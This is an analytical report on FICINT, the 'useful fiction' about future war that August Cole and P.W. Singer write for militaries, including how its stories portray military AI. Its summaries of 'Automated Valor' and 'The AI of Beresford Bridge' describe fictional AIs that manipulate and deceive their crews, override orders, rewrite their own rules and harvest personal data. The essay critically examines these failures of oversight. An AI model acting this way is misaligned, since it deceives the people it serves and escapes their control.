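# FICINT and "useful fiction": August Cole, P.W. Singer and the use of stories to think about military AI

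## What is FICINT, and how did defence planners come to commission it?

FICINT, short for "fictional intelligence", is fiction about near-future conflict, based on documented research and written for people who plan for war. It can be a novel, a short story or a comic. Its best-known practitioners are August Cole, a former defence-industry reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, and Peter Warren Singer, a political scientist at the think tank New America. Cole and Singer, who also call it "useful fiction", became known for *Ghost Fleet* (2015), a thriller about a war between the United States and China. They have since written commissioned stories for armed forces in the United States, Britain, Australia and Norway.

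The word FICINT imitates the abbreviations that intelligence services use for their sources, such as HUMINT for human sources and SIGINT for intercepted signals. In *Thinking The Unthinkable With Useful Fiction*, an article from autumn 2020, Cole and Singer argue that FICINT now adds another tool, just as SIGINT joined HUMINT when communications technology advanced. The analogy is loose, because an agent or an intercepted call gives the analyst new facts, whereas the writer of a useful-fiction story mostly starts from facts that somebody has already gathered and puts them into a form that busy people will read. The article also compares the practice to parents blending spinach into a fruit smoothie, which fits better. Cole and Singer further claim that putting research into a narrative can draw out new insights, but that needs separate evidence.

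Cole almost certainly coined the word FICINT. James Holmes of the US Naval War College, who had heard Cole lecture on the subject, called it "Cole's neologism" in a 2018 essay that reappeared in The National Interest as *Want to Be a Good Strategist?* (2021). The page for a 2019 Army War College podcast, War Room's *FICINT*, also credits Cole alone. In *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction* (2023), the US Air Force colonel Mark Jacobsen credits both Cole and Singer, but he cites the 2020 article, in which neither man claims to have coined the word. The evidence for the usual date, 2015, is weaker. Wikipedia's *FicInt* traces the word to a Twitter hashtag from that year.

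### Precedents

Soldiers wrote instructive stories about war long before the term FICINT existed. Andrew Liptak's *How the US military uses sci-fi to imagine the future of war* (2020) begins with *The Battle of Dorking*, which the British officer George Chesney published in 1871 as a warning against complacency, after the Franco-Prussian War had shown what the German army could do. Ernest Swinton's *The Defence of Duffer's Drift* (1904) taught small-unit tactics to junior officers through the story of Lieutenant Backsight Forethought, who dreams six times of defending a river crossing and carries the lessons of each failure into the next dream. In the late 1970s General Sir John Hackett's *The Third World War* described a Soviet invasion of West Germany that grows into a global conflict, and the NATO troops who would have had to fight that war read it eagerly. The closest precedent came from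 the Canadian army, which had produced long reports on what the world might look like in 2025, found that they were not much use in that form, and hired the science fiction author Karl Schroeder to turn them into a novella. In *Crisis in Zefra* (2005), a squad of Canadian peacekeepers with drone swarms and new body armour fights its way through an African city.

Cole and Singer say that useful fiction differs from older war stories because it deliberately fuses narrative with research. *Crisis in Zefra*, a commissioned work, had already done that ten years before *Ghost Fleet*. Cole and Singer added a name, a habit of printing their sources, a set of written rules and, eventually, a business.

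### The Art of Future Warfare project and *Ghost Fleet*

The institutional history starts at the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington. According to Liptak, a fellow there named Steven Grundman watched his son play the video game *Call of Duty: Black Ops II* and began to wonder what artists could offer the defence industry. Grundman convened a panel that included Cole, the novelist David Brin and the game's writer and director, Dave Anthony. (Singer had been a consultant on the game.) The panel led to the Art of Future Warfare project, which Cole directed. The project ran contests to bring in writers and artists from outside the defence world, and it paid established authors for new work. The Atlantic Council collected the first year's work in an anthology, *War Stories from the Future* (2015), with a foreword by Martin Dempsey, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Ken Liu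 wrote about privateers in cyber war, and Madeline Ashby about street vendors in a hyper-connected Korean city as war breaks out. The winning contest entries included Alec Meden's story about drone operations in space and Ashley Henley's, written as a president's address after a catastrophic cyberattack.

Cole was writing *Ghost Fleet* with Singer over the same period. In the novel, a council of officers and tycoons called the Directorate has replaced the Chinese Communist Party. Newly discovered energy reserves have made China rich, and the Directorate takes the opportunity to attack the United States without warning. Its forces disable American satellites, exploit infected microchips in American weapons, sink much of the US Pacific fleet and occupy Hawaii. The plot follows US Marines who wage an insurgency on the islands, and the refit of the USS *Zumwalt*, a real destroyer, with a railgun,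 which fires projectiles by electromagnetic force instead of explosives. The *Zumwalt* leads a task force back to Hawaii to clear the way for a landing. The railgun turns the battle in the Americans' favour, and the book ends as one of the gun's rounds hits a decisive target.

The novel has research endnotes. In the U.S. Army's *Author discusses theoretical future conflict*, Cole called them "unusual for a novel" and said they helped build credibility. Nobody in government had commissioned the book, and it first reached officers as a commercial thriller. Jacobsen recounts that commanders then told their subordinates to read it, and Cole and Singer became sought-after speakers. By 2020 the two counted more than 75 military and government organisations that had invited them to brief the book's lessons.

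The sources disagree about when the novel and the Art of Future Warfare project began. Cole and Singer wrote in 2020 that they started *Ghost Fleet* in 2013, and Singer gave the same year in an interview with AMU Edge. *Ghost Fleet, Ten Years Later* (Singer and Cole, 2025) gives 2012. Two statements against one favour 2013, though all three come from Cole and Singer themselves. For the project, Liptak gives 2013, while Cole's biography at the Atlantic Council has him directing it "from its inception in 2014 through 2017". The later date fits better with an anthology that marked the end of the first year in November 2015, though Grundman's idea may have been a little older. Both dates for the novel fall before the project formally opened, so *Ghost Fleet* was not a product of the project.

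Officers were receptive partly because most American defence thinking in the early 2010s concerned terrorism and insurgency, and Cole and Singer wanted to bring attention back to war between great powers. Melissa Flagg of the Army Research Laboratory gave Liptak another reason. Global spending on research and development had risen from $860 billion in 2003 to more than $1.7 trillion by 2020, much of it outside the United States, and with the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq scaled down, planners were again thinking decades ahead. They had to choose equipment that would take many years to build, while their rivals' technology was changing fast. There were plenty of reports on the subject, but it was harder to get people to read them.

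### NATO's first anthology

NATO followed in November 2016 with *Visions of Warfare 2036*, a collection that Cole edited with Trina Marie Phillips. It was published by Allied Command Transformation, which is responsible for the alliance's long-term military development. The foreword presents the book as a "proof of concept" for using stories in planning. A company, SciFutures, recruited the writers and gave them a profile of the future that it had drawn from the command's foresight studies and technology surveys. Discussion questions follow the stories. After "Skyfall", in which insurgents disable the drones that guard a reservoir in Kyrgyzstan, the editors ask how NATO can protect the satellites it depends on and when it will begin to deploy lethal autonomous systems regularly.

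### The rules

*Burn-In*, Cole and Singer's second novel, came out in 2020. In it, FBI agent Lara Keegan field-tests a police robot and hunts a terrorist through a Washington transformed by automation. That autumn, Cole and Singer set out their method in the article on useful fiction, under the heading "The Rules of the Real".

A story should take place in the real world, ideally somewhere readers would recognise, such as a bar in Hawaii or Union Station in Washington. Its characters should be people who might plausibly be there, and they should behave as such people would. "A Warning From Tomorrow", which opens the March 2020 report of the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, for example, follows a congressional staffer who has to draft legislation after a wave of cyberattacks. Congressional staff were among the readers the commission most wanted to reach. A story must also have fog and friction,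 the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's terms for uncertainty in war and for everything that goes wrong in it. Cole and Singer's example is "The War That Never Was?", by the retired admiral James Winnefeld and the former CIA chief Michael Morell, in which American plans and domestic politics prove unready for a crisis over Taiwan.

The best-known rule bans vaporware, the software trade's word for products that a company has announced but not built. Every technology in the story must already exist or be in development. In *Burn-In*, each mention of AI or robotics has a citation to a real system or a plan for one. Cole and Singer also take from the novelist William Gibson the idea that new technology arrives unevenly. An FBI agent in *Burn-In* has augmented-reality glasses that pull data from face-recognition cameras, but the bureau's network connects poorly with the Washington police's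 older equipment. The timeline must also be realistic, reaching no more than a generation or two ahead. "Automated Valor", a story Cole wrote for the British Army about the crew of an infantry fighting vehicle, looks about 20 years ahead. Cole and Singer think that beyond a generation or two science shades into magic, and they scorn weapons programmes with confident plans into the 2080s.

Research for a story should be as disciplined as research for nonfiction, with archives, surveys of experts and interviews. For *Ghost Fleet*, Cole and Singer spoke to ship captains, fighter pilots, Chinese generals and hackers from the Anonymous collective, as they explain in Vanguard's *Q & A about Ghost Fleet*. Writers should also show their sources, as Cole and Singer did in the novel's endnotes. A well-researched book must still hold the reader's interest. Someone once told Cole and Singer about wanting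 to write a *Ghost Fleet* for American health policy, but could not say who the characters were or what happened to them, and the project went no further.

These rules are stricter than most thriller writers would accept, but they constrain a story's technology much more than its politics. An endnote can show that engineers are building a railgun, but not that a Directorate will replace the Chinese Communist Party, and Jacobsen calls the novel's path to war "contrived and unrealistic". The vaporware rule also allows weapons that never reach a fleet, because it accepts anything "in development". The US Navy later ended its railgun programme, too early in Singer and Cole's view. A story can therefore pass every technical test and still describe a war that nobody has reason to expect.

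NATO ACT had worked on a different principle. In his foreword to *Visions of Warfare*, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Lofgren says that the authors were free of military strictures and of "the subliminal requirement to be 'realistic'". In "Skyfall", for example, military satellites have force shields, and nanobots meant to clean up pollution have contaminated the region's water. "Bandwidth", in which a British sergeant in Russian-occupied Vilnius plants a server that looks like a PlayStation, is more realistic and could meet most of the 2020 rules as it stands. A planner can look up the source for a doubtful detail in *Ghost Fleet* but not for a force shield, though the shield may still start a worthwhile argument about satellites. In this respect the anthology is looser than the FICINT that Cole and Singer later defined, even though Cole helped to edit it.

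A more recent NATO project, *NATO 2099*, is looser still and easily confused with the first. It came from the NATO Defense College, a separate body, and Cole and Singer did not run it. According to NATO (2024), the college called for stories in October 2023, published 15 of them in April 2024 for the alliance's 75th anniversary, and merged the contributions of 34 authors into a graphic novel. The organisers took inspiration from France's Red Team Défense, in which science fiction authors and scriptwriters work with scientific and military experts on future threats. The stories feature telepathic weapons and an AI state that joins the alliance. Their 75-year horizon puts them well outside the 2020 rules.

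### From novel to business

Cole and Singer took individual commissions for some years before founding Useful Fiction LLC in 2021, according to Wikipedia. The company writes stories for governments and corporations, supplies narratives for wargames, and trains clients to write their own. In *Telling Tales*, Meredith Roaten describes a three-day event at which the president of the Joint Special Operations University, a retired colonel with a long record of policy papers, learned storytelling alongside people who had worked on *The Mandalorian* and *Band of Brothers*. For the Norwegian Army, the company turned the lessons of a series of wargames on AI and autonomous systems into a story called "Arctic Night". The company says in *Visualizing Strategies, Research, and Reports* that briefers used the story all the way up to the minister of defence, and that a popular magazine reprinted it for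 young officers who would not normally read the report. By September 2025, Singer and Cole counted more than 60 partners, including every US military service.

The British commission is the easiest to examine, because the government published the result. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the research arm of the Ministry of Defence, hired the pair to write eight stories about technologies that might matter over the next 20 years, from quantum computing to human enhancement. Singer and Cole (2021), in *Stories From Tomorrow*, worked interviews with experts into the plots and put a factual briefing on quantum computing before the first story. They also borrowed from British military history, so that a rout by an enemy with quantum computers recalls Dunkirk. The collection has a 2021 copyright but was not published until February 2023. Dstl states on the government's page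 for the collection, *Stories from the Future*, that the stories are "not meant to be a prediction". *Full Content for LLMs*, a summary by the pair's company, Useful Fiction, wrongly lists the collection as a US Army commission, which is a reason to check its other claims about clients.

The US Army commissioned a whole novel, *Task Force Talon: A Novel of the Army's Next Fight*. Conference organisers handed out an excerpt in October 2024, and Army Times' *Army taps Ghost Fleet authors to write novel on multi-domain warfare* (2024) outlined the plot. (The reporter, Hope Hodge Seck, disclosed past consulting work for Useful Fiction.) Major Derek Washington joins a new unit in an unnamed allied country and soon finds himself in a large-scale war, with hostile drones constantly overhead and AI-generated disinformation aimed at soldiers' families. The book is meant to teach the lessons of Field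 Manual 3-0, the Army's manual on operations, along with those of recent wars and exercises. The Army had not set a release date then; in September 2025 Singer and Cole said they had just completed the book.

*Task Force Talon* shows how much the relationship with the military had changed. Outsiders wrote *Ghost Fleet* to unsettle the Pentagon's assumptions, whereas the new novel teaches soldiers the Army's own doctrine. A story can teach doctrine well, but an officer who reads it for an independent view of the next war should know who commissioned it.

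Singer and Cole now write for both the public and clients. In February 2026 the news site Defense One (2026) launched "Fictional Intelligence", a monthly column of their short stories. The first was about space, special operations forces and China's presence in Latin America. *Operation LOCK-IN* (Cole and Singer, 2026), which came out in June, follows near-future special operations teams on an irregular-warfare mission. Cole and Singer wrote the book in support of US Special Operations Command, and the Joint Special Operations University published it without changes. Other armies also write such fiction themselves. The Australian Army's *Autonomous Gauntlet* (2026), published a month later, is about autonomous systems in small teams, and its introduction places it in a tradition that runs from Tom Clancy through *Ghost Fleet*.

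## What do the stories say about military AI and autonomy?

Autonomous machines appear throughout this fiction, but their authority varies greatly. Some only patrol a reservoir or manage air traffic. Others advise a minister or work beside a police officer, and in two stories an AI commands soldiers. The people around these machines often struggle to tell whether the machines are still working properly, and the best stories are about that difficulty.

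### Machines that lose their connection

In "Skyfall", from NATO's *Visions of Warfare 2036*, armed drones called Patrollers guard the Toktogul Reservoir in Kyrgyzstan. They distinguish friend from foe, fly their own routes and return on their own to recharge. Bernardo, the Spanish engineer who designed them, has made sure that nobody can hack the drones or the military satellites that guide them. The insurgents get around the encryption by crashing thousands of civilian satellites into one another, which creates debris that destroys the military ones. Without a satellite link, the Patrollers circle above the water and wait for a handheld laser beacon to guide them back. Bernardo insists on carrying the beacon himself, but he was so confident in his work that he never charged it. He tells headquarters that someone is jamming it, then throws it into the reservoir.

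The drones' software does what Bernardo designed it to do. He overlooked the drones' dependence on satellites that any passing wreckage could destroy, and nobody else inspected the backup. The circling is easy to defend, since few commanders would want armed drones to keep choosing targets when they cannot navigate. Planners have to decide in advance whether a machine that loses contact should wait, go home or fight on, and each choice has risks. The editors at NATO Allied Command Transformation come close to this issue in the questions after the story, where they ask what the limits of true autonomy in drones are and whether NATO's operating concepts reflect them. Their question about when NATO will deploy lethal autonomous systems does not address whether it should.

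The network fails on a larger scale in "A Glimmer of Hope", one of the stories Singer and Cole wrote for Dstl. An enemy with quantum computers has broken the encryption of a British landing force, and a squad's drone flies into the squad's own robot. An officer has to run from trench to trench telling the marines to stop transmitting, an order he would normally send over the network. The Royal Navy can rescue the survivors because its sailors still keep watch with binoculars and signal with flags.

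"Silent Skies", in the same collection, is written as a news report from London in 2040. Attackers have hidden their drones among the morning's deliveries and killed more than 300 people. An expert in the story suggests that the automated traffic system may have cleared some of the drones by mistake and then repeated the error with hundreds more. A tired human controller would probably have made fewer mistakes at once. The government proposes backdoors that would let the authorities take over any drone that leaves its expected path. Readers of "A Glimmer of Hope" may wonder whether others would use those backdoors too.

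### Advisers whose work is hard to check

In "The Taskmasters", another of the NATO stories, children around the world earn points for finding hidden soldiers in drone footage of a Polish forest. The Taskmasters, who run the game, fire a missile at each soldier the children find. Nico, who works for a NATO task force, has traced one of the players to a shopping mall in Montevideo. His AI, which can analyse every camera feed within five kilometres, scans the shoppers' heart rates, sweat and brain activity but finds no threat. Nico switches off its display, watches the crowd himself and notices a girl of about twelve who is absorbed in her screen and much too calm. He marks her as a target and cuts off her access. A spike in her brain activity and a smug little smile convince him that he is right, and commandos drug her and fly her out of the country.

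The AI misses the girl because all her readings are normal. One of the printed questions is how NATO will know when AI alone cannot accomplish a mission. The story shows that this is hard, because a mistaken report of "no threat" looks exactly like a correct one. Nico overrules the AI on a hunch that the author has made correct, but a real analyst with the same confidence would sometimes send commandos after an innocent child. None of the printed questions mention that risk. The enemy's system also has humans in it, since every missile follows a child's click. A rule requiring a human in the loop would not exclude the girl, even though Nico doubts that she understands what it means to kill somebody.

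"The Measure of a Mind", written for Dstl, takes the form of a secret research note to the British foreign secretary, dated October 2045. A foreign leader, code-named CORPORAL, is threatening to invade a neighbouring province to protect his ethnic kin, and the prime minister is about to meet him. An AI system called ACRUX has studied the people around CORPORAL and 29 years of his social media activity, down to how long he lingers over different kinds of advertisement. It concludes that the province is in no real crisis, that his generals are afraid of a war they are not ready for, and that he is psychologically incapable of keeping any commitment. The analysts recommend that negotiators use these findings "based on ACRUX 98.7% fidelity".

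The story ends at the recommendation, without anything going wrong. The weak point is the percentage, because the note does not define "fidelity" and gives one figure for three very different judgements, about public opinion in a province, the private fears of generals and the character of one man. A survey could test the first, but nobody could test the third before the summit. The note's only evidence of past accuracy is that ACRUX predicted CORPORAL's rise 14 months before he took office. Readers will tend to believe ACRUX anyway, because CORPORAL is plainly modelled on Hitler before the Munich agreement of 1938 and they know what followed. A real minister would not have that hindsight, and would need to ask before the summit what the percentage measures and what evidence would change the assessment.

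### AI in command

Cole's "Automated Valor" gives an AI far more power. The British Army's Concepts Branch wanted the story to provoke debate about operations in the 2030s, and the U.S. Naval Institute published it in its magazine *Proceedings* in May 2018. Three soldiers, Sticky, JoJo and C, are fighting Chinese forces in Djibouti in 2039, in an armoured vehicle commanded by an AI named Churchill. Churchill talks to each of them in whatever voice will get the best performance. C hears the wartime prime minister, and Sticky hears his American mother. Churchill chooses the route and the plan, while the soldiers drive, handle weapons and communications, and make repairs. Churchill needs a human's agreement to take full control of the vehicle's armed rear half. In *The Future of Warfighting?*, Cole compared the crew's life to *Black Mirror*, the television series about technology gone wrong.

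During the battle, a Chinese AI built to subvert other machines attacks Churchill, whose voice breaks up and then stops. JoJo suspects that the enemy has taken over their commander. He covers a camera with his boot and draws a finger across his throat, the crew's agreed signal, and they prepare to destroy their own vehicle. Then Churchill comes back, passes several identity checks and announces that the mission has changed. The Chinese have captured the AI from another British vehicle, and Churchill has learned from the attacking AI where the captured one is.

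The checks satisfy the crew that Churchill is neither badly damaged nor compromised, but they do not show that headquarters wants the new mission. Churchill says that headquarters knows about the capture and is unsure what to do, and nobody calls headquarters to ask. The crew is following a machine that has just been in contact with the enemy and wants to find one of its own kind. How could they verify such an order, especially when using the radio might get them killed?

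The requirement for human approval is also weaker than it seems. Churchill announces the decision to split the vehicle, and raises C's dose of drugs, before asking whether the crew agree. It has also used them as bait without telling them. Sticky, who is from Taiwan, is serving to earn British citizenship, and Churchill has hinted that it might "fudge" the last of her points. When the others work out that they were bait, she keeps quiet. The people who must approve the machine's actions therefore depend on it for their safety, their drugs and, in one case, citizenship.

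The U.S. Naval Institute also published a response, written as an after-action review, whose author doubts that soldiers would follow such a commander. The author argues that soldiers follow leaders they admire and hope to resemble, and that a machine with no life to lose cannot be a hero, but concedes that judgement better than any human's might be enough. Cole anticipated part of this objection. When Sticky and C tease Churchill about being immortal, it says that it is not, and the captured AI is in real danger. But the crew can eject a drive with backups of Churchill from the past 72 hours, which no human officer has. The objection is reasonable, but the events of the story suggest the opposite danger, that a tired crew will obey a persuasive machine too readily.

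In "The AI of Beresford Bridge", another Dstl story, Major James Junod commands the opposing side in a British Army exercise. He gives control of his force to ABLE, a system that started out at an American video game studio, and lets it write new instructions where the existing ones get in the way of winning. ABLE beats the modernised force that the exercise was supposed to validate, so thoroughly that it embarrasses the Army. It puts a corporal in charge of a company, and she performs brilliantly, but Junod cannot explain the choice and doubts that ABLE could explain it in terms a human would understand. ABLE also deliberately wrecks some of its own drones and gathers personal data on everyone involved, including the referees, down to the favourite films of a brigadier's wife.

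Junod's mentor, Brigadier Telley, calls the result a loss because ABLE broke so many rules, possibly including the laws of war. Junod answers that handing over command was itself a command decision and that Britain's enemies have fewer rules. The story's title supports Junod's view, since it refers to a British tank exercise of 1934 whose lessons, according to the collection's preface, British senior officers ignored and the German army used. Telley's objection is still a good one, because winning by ignoring limits is little evidence of how well ABLE would fight within them. Before another exercise, the army would have to decide which limits the software must be unable to change, and who is responsible for the result if it crosses them.

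Cole has also worked on such questions outside fiction, with the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). PRIO's *Warring with Machines* lists Cole as an external member of a project on military AI and virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy concerned with character. PRIO's *Giant Fake Ladybugs on Tanks?* describes Cole as head of the project's strategy team. The project aims to produce moral guidelines for using AI in physical combat, cyber operations and strategic planning, according to Case Western Reserve University (2021). One result is a paper by Cole, Howard and colleagues (2024), *Artificial Intelligence in Military Planning and Operations*, which looks for the ethical issues in each phase of an operation, including intelligence gathering and command.

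### Partners

In "None Shall Pass", from the NATO anthology, Russian robot tanks destroy a French lieutenant's squad of fighting machines and break through the line, though the story at first seems to promote teaming humans with machines. The lieutenant, Brigitte Bonhomme, rides in one machine and directs five identical ones, so that the enemy cannot tell which of them holds the human. Before the squad is destroyed, the narrator declares that AI by itself is no match for a human linked to a machine.

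Bonhomme's AI has been steadying her nerves through an implant. She fights so calmly and methodically that the enemy's AI detects the other machines copying her aim, identifies her vehicle and turns every tank on it. She reflects that too much calm has its drawbacks. As the fight gets worse, she takes over the steering and leaves the AI to fire at the most immediate threat. She gives up the decision to shoot when she is under the most pressure, and none of the characters remark on it.

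Singer and Cole develop a partnership more slowly in *Burn-In*. The title refers to a field test under real conditions, as Kirkus Reviews' *Burn-In* explains, and the test subject is TAMS, a robot that FBI agent Lara Keegan has to teach. In a comic scene from the excerpt *An A.I. Revolution Transforms America*, they interrupt a robbery at a Washington restaurant, and Keegan tells TAMS to hold one suspect and read him his rights. When another robber opens fire, TAMS ignores the shots and keeps reciting a Wikipedia summary of a Supreme Court case. TAMS has done nothing wrong by its own rules, because it kept hold of the suspect as ordered. A human partner would have known that the order had lapsed, or at least that the recitation could wait. Somebody has to decide how much freedom a robot should have to reach that conclusion by itself.

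American University's *Book Review*, by the graduate student Reid Barbier, describes how TAMS develops from little better than a drone into a capable partner that still lacks human intuition. Barbier sees TAMS and its human partner as Cole and Singer's model for living with automation. The city around them is much less hopeful. Software has replaced lawyers and financiers as well as manual workers, and jobless people wander the streets in virtual-reality headsets. Even the FBI's advanced equipment connects badly with the local police's systems. Cole and Singer conclude from this that a country's plans for competing with other great powers will fail if its domestic foundations are crumbling. This is perhaps the novel's most useful point for a defence planner, because a ministry can buy an excellent robot and still have no plan for the unemployment that such machines cause.

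Singer and Cole (2026) returned to mixed units of people and machines in *Across the line*, a story about how Army infantry, armour and robotic systems might fight together. Defense One published it on 31 October 2026, a month after reporting that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was planning an "Autonomous Warfare Command". An army that wants robots beside its infantry and tanks has to decide whether the officers on the spot or a separate organisation should command them.

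### How Cole and Singer built *Operation LOCK-IN*

Singer explained how *Operation LOCK-IN* was put together at a special operations conference in May 2026. According to his slides (Singer 2026, *Envisioning the Future of SOF Warfare*), US Special Operations Command (SOCOM) asked for a scenario based on real trends, and the story combines three kinds of material.

The first is technology that special operations forces and their enemies may both have by the 2030s, including more capable AI, mission-management software and increasingly autonomous robots. The second is Chinese military thought. "Intelligentized warfare" uses AI and large amounts of data to link battlefield awareness, precision strikes and psychological operations. "Cognitive warfare" targets an opponent's perceptions and decisions, while "dissipative warfare" means keeping order in one's own system and creating disorder in the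 enemy's. China also practises civil-military fusion, in which commercial companies and the armed forces share talent and technology. The third is what SOCOM does well. Its forces are active in more than 140 countries and have decades of combat experience and long-standing ties to local partners.

Cole and Singer began the plot with what China's leaders fear most and designed a mission only SOCOM could perform. In about 2030, American intelligence learns that China is about to attack a US ally. Special operations teams around the world secretly put hundreds of targets at risk, starting with a freighter full of rare earth minerals in the harbour of Dar es Salaam. Each target matters to China's supply chains, its arms industry, or the political and financial fortunes of its leaders and their families. The Americans hope to frighten China's leaders out of the attack, using China's own ideas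 about cognitive and dissipative warfare.

The head of SOCOM watches all this from Tampa. No one person could check the reasoning behind hundreds of targets or work out how the combined threats would influence a few leaders in Beijing. A real commander would have to trust a large staff and, increasingly, its planning software. One wrong assumption about what those leaders value could distort the entire list. The same problem arises with ACRUX, but here there are many more people to misjudge.

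As in *Ghost Fleet*, Cole and Singer's open-source research can support single details but not the politics. China's leaders might back down, or they might just as well treat hundreds of secret missions as the start of a war. Singer ends his talk by asking how SOCOM could build the doctrine, training, technology and relationships to make such an operation possible. Like the NATO editors' question about lethal autonomous systems, his question leaves out whether to go ahead at all, which a planning group using the story would do well to discuss first.

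### Whose judgement the authors trust

The two NATO stories from 2016 in which people work alongside AI put human insight first. Nico sees what the AI cannot, and Bonhomme's narrator insists that machines need people, even though the battle goes badly. In the later British commissions, the machine usually sees further. Churchill lays a trap that the crew do not recognise, ABLE finds a talented corporal whom the army had overlooked, and ACRUX detects the fear among CORPORAL's generals. Different writers worked on the two collections, so the contrast does not show one author changing their mind, and each writer decided in advance who would be right. A planner who reads only one collection will get a lopsided idea of when to overrule a machine.

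Lost or corrupted connections repeatedly cause trouble in the stories. Critics of lethal autonomous weapons often worry that one will mistake a civilian for a fighter, but surprisingly, no such mistake drives the plot of "Skyfall", "The Taskmasters" or "Automated Valor". Cole's "Automated Valor" comes closest. About 270 civilians live in the tower above the garage where Churchill's crew are fighting, and Churchill later orders the crew to log a hired gunship's fire in case the gunship hits a wedding and they have to explain themselves at a court martial.

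## Has useful fiction changed what military organisations do?

Cole and Singer claim three benefits for useful fiction. A story makes unfamiliar research understandable, because the reader sees a new technology through the eyes of someone who has to live with it. It also stirs emotion, which in their view moves people to act when understanding alone does not. People also read stories and recommend them to friends, which hardly anyone does with a white paper. Useful Fiction now also advertises "change management", meaning help for leaders who want to persuade an organisation to accept a new plan.

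The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which included members of Congress, spent a year on a report with 182 pages and 80 recommendations. According to Cole and Singer, it feared that officials would ignore the report until it was too late, as they had ignored long reports on terrorism before September 2001. It therefore replaced the usual preface with a story, "A Warning From Tomorrow", whose main character is a congressional staffer. Real staffers were meant to imagine living through their own nightmare, then turn the page to a list of policies for avoiding it. Useful Fiction says the commission wanted to "generate emotions" that would draw attention to its recommendations.

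Representative Mike Gallagher, the commission's co-chairman, praised the story for "making the stakes clear to every reader", but he was a client describing its purpose, which doesn't show that it worked. Even if Congress had adopted all 80 recommendations, the story would be only one possible reason, since the commission's own members could promote them in Congress.

There is more evidence that people read the stories. The company turned a 21-page Australian white paper on reforming the defence force and its education into "Eye for a Storm", a story about an officer on a future embassy evacuation. It says the story reached over a hundred times as many readers as the paper, including Australia's chief of defence and at least seven American four-star officers. It doesn't give the number of readers for either, so the story's readership may still be small. The claim is plausible, though, and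 it matters because a plan is unlikely to change anything if nobody reads it.

### Readers, briefings and investigations

Officers do read *Ghost Fleet*. Barthelemy (2016), in *Book describes new Pearl Harbor attack, this time by China*, reported for the news agency AFP that several senior US military officials had told their troops to read it, and Jacobsen says the same of numerous commanders. According to Singer's web page for the novel, *Ghost Fleet*, it is on the professional reading lists of the US Army, Navy and Marine Corps, among others. *Ghost Fleet by P.W. Singer and A. Cole*, a page from the U.S. Coast Guard's leadership office, independently confirms one of the listings. The CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* also reviewed the book, though it disclaims any government endorsement of its reviewers' opinions. Stratford (2016), in *Review Ghost Fleet*, noted the novel's nearly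 400 endnotes and thought that its picture of an insecure electronics supply chain gave intelligence officers much to think about.

The figures of more than 75 organisations briefed and more than 60 partners come from Cole and Singer themselves. Jacobsen confirms that the two became sought-after speakers, and the British and American governments have published some of the work they commissioned, so the general picture is sound even if nobody outside the company has checked the totals. The totals measure demand for the pair's work rather than its effect, since a headquarters can invite two novelists to speak and change nothing afterwards.

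Cole and Singer's best anecdote about influence takes place in the Tank, the secure room where the Joint Chiefs of Staff meet. An admiral yawned, and the admiral beside him asked why. The first said he had stayed up late reading *Ghost Fleet*, which had scared him because one of its nightmare scenarios involved his own programme and an endnote showed that it was not made up. The other admiral promised to look into it, and this eventually led to an investigation to fix the vulnerability.

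If the conversation happened as Cole and Singer tell it, it is the strongest evidence for their method, since the plot got the admiral's attention and the endnote persuaded him that the problem was real. But they don't name the admirals or the vulnerability, so nobody else can check what the investigation found or whether it would have happened anyway. They also write of "multiple investigations". New Lines Magazine's *The Imagined Intelligence Seducing the Military* puts the number at three and also lists testimony before Congress and changes to military training, but it attributes all of this to Cole and Singer's public statements.

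Singer and Cole made their boldest claim in the 2025 interview, when they said that useful fiction had helped make the case for "literally billion-dollar investments that wouldn't have been approved otherwise". They did not name any of these investments. Naming one would make the claim easier to check, but it would still be hard to prove that the money depended on the story, because officials seldom approve a billion dollars for a single reason.

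The timing makes it even harder to isolate the novel's influence. Jacobsen thinks its greatest contribution may have been to popularise the idea that a war between the United States and China was possible, but says it complemented an existing push in Washington to turn towards the Pacific. Robert Work, the Pentagon's second-ranking official when the book came out, had read it, but he was also warning repeatedly that America would lose its technological lead without new investment. A novel that confirms what powerful people already suspect can strengthen their case, but it will also get credit for decisions they would have made anyway.

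### The Navy's "Ghost Fleet"

Cole and Singer write that the US Navy named a $3.6 billion programme of unmanned ships "Ghost Fleet", which they offer as an example of their novel's effect on policy. This claim is specific enough to check in public records.

The programme was real, but the figure is doubtful. The article they cite, USNI News' *Navy Wants 10-Ship Armed Unmanned ‘Ghost Fleet’ To Supplement Its Manned Force* (2019), puts the cost of the ships at about $2.7 billion over five years. Military Times' *A classified Pentagon maritime drone program is about to get its moment* (2019) gives the same number. Tiron's *‘Ghost Fleet’ Aimed at China, Russia Spooks Some in Congress* gives a larger total of $4.8 billion, but that covers four classes of drone vessel, of which the Ghost Fleet was the largest.

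The phrase "ghost fleet" is older than the novel. Clayton (2008), in *The Historic American Engineering Record's Maritime documentation Project*, used it for the inactive ships that the US government has kept in reserve since 1946. Cole and Singer took their title from the same usage. Navy Times (2015) explained that it refers to 18 mothballed ships that the Navy has to bring back after the Chinese attack in the novel. "Ghost" is also an obvious joke about ships with nobody on board, and an engineer could make it without having read the book.

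The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office, which finds new uses for existing weapons and technology, used the name "Ghost Fleet" before the Navy did. Inside Defense reported that the office had asked for money in the 2018 budget to start a "Ghost Fleet" of prototype unmanned vessels. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2018) lists the project at $206 million for 2018 and $187.7 million for 2019. Other projects on the list include AVATAR and Hurt Locker, which are film titles, and LiTE Saber, which looks like a *Star Wars* pun. The novel was going round the Pentagon and is a plausible source for the name, but the budget entry gives no reason for choosing it.

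Borrowing the name would show that somebody in the office liked the book, but not that the book led anyone to build the ships. Officials gave other reasons at the time. Military Times reported that the Navy wanted to counter weapons designed to keep its large warships far from an enemy's coast, and Rear Admiral Ronald Boxall cited a study of the future fleet and the Navy's own wargames to support having more small vessels. The novel's ghost fleet consists of old ships with crews, almost the opposite of what the Navy proposed to buy.

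### What research on persuasion can show

Cole and Singer also cite social science, in a 2017 *International Studies Quarterly* article by J. Furman Daniel III and Paul Musgrave, when they write that "synthetic experiences" influence policymakers at least as much as "canonical academic sources" do. Synthetic experiences are the impressions of world politics that people gain from fiction instead of from events. Daniel and Musgrave discuss *Ghost Fleet*, and Cole and Singer quote their view that the novel "may be more effective at converting readers than conventionally presented arguments".

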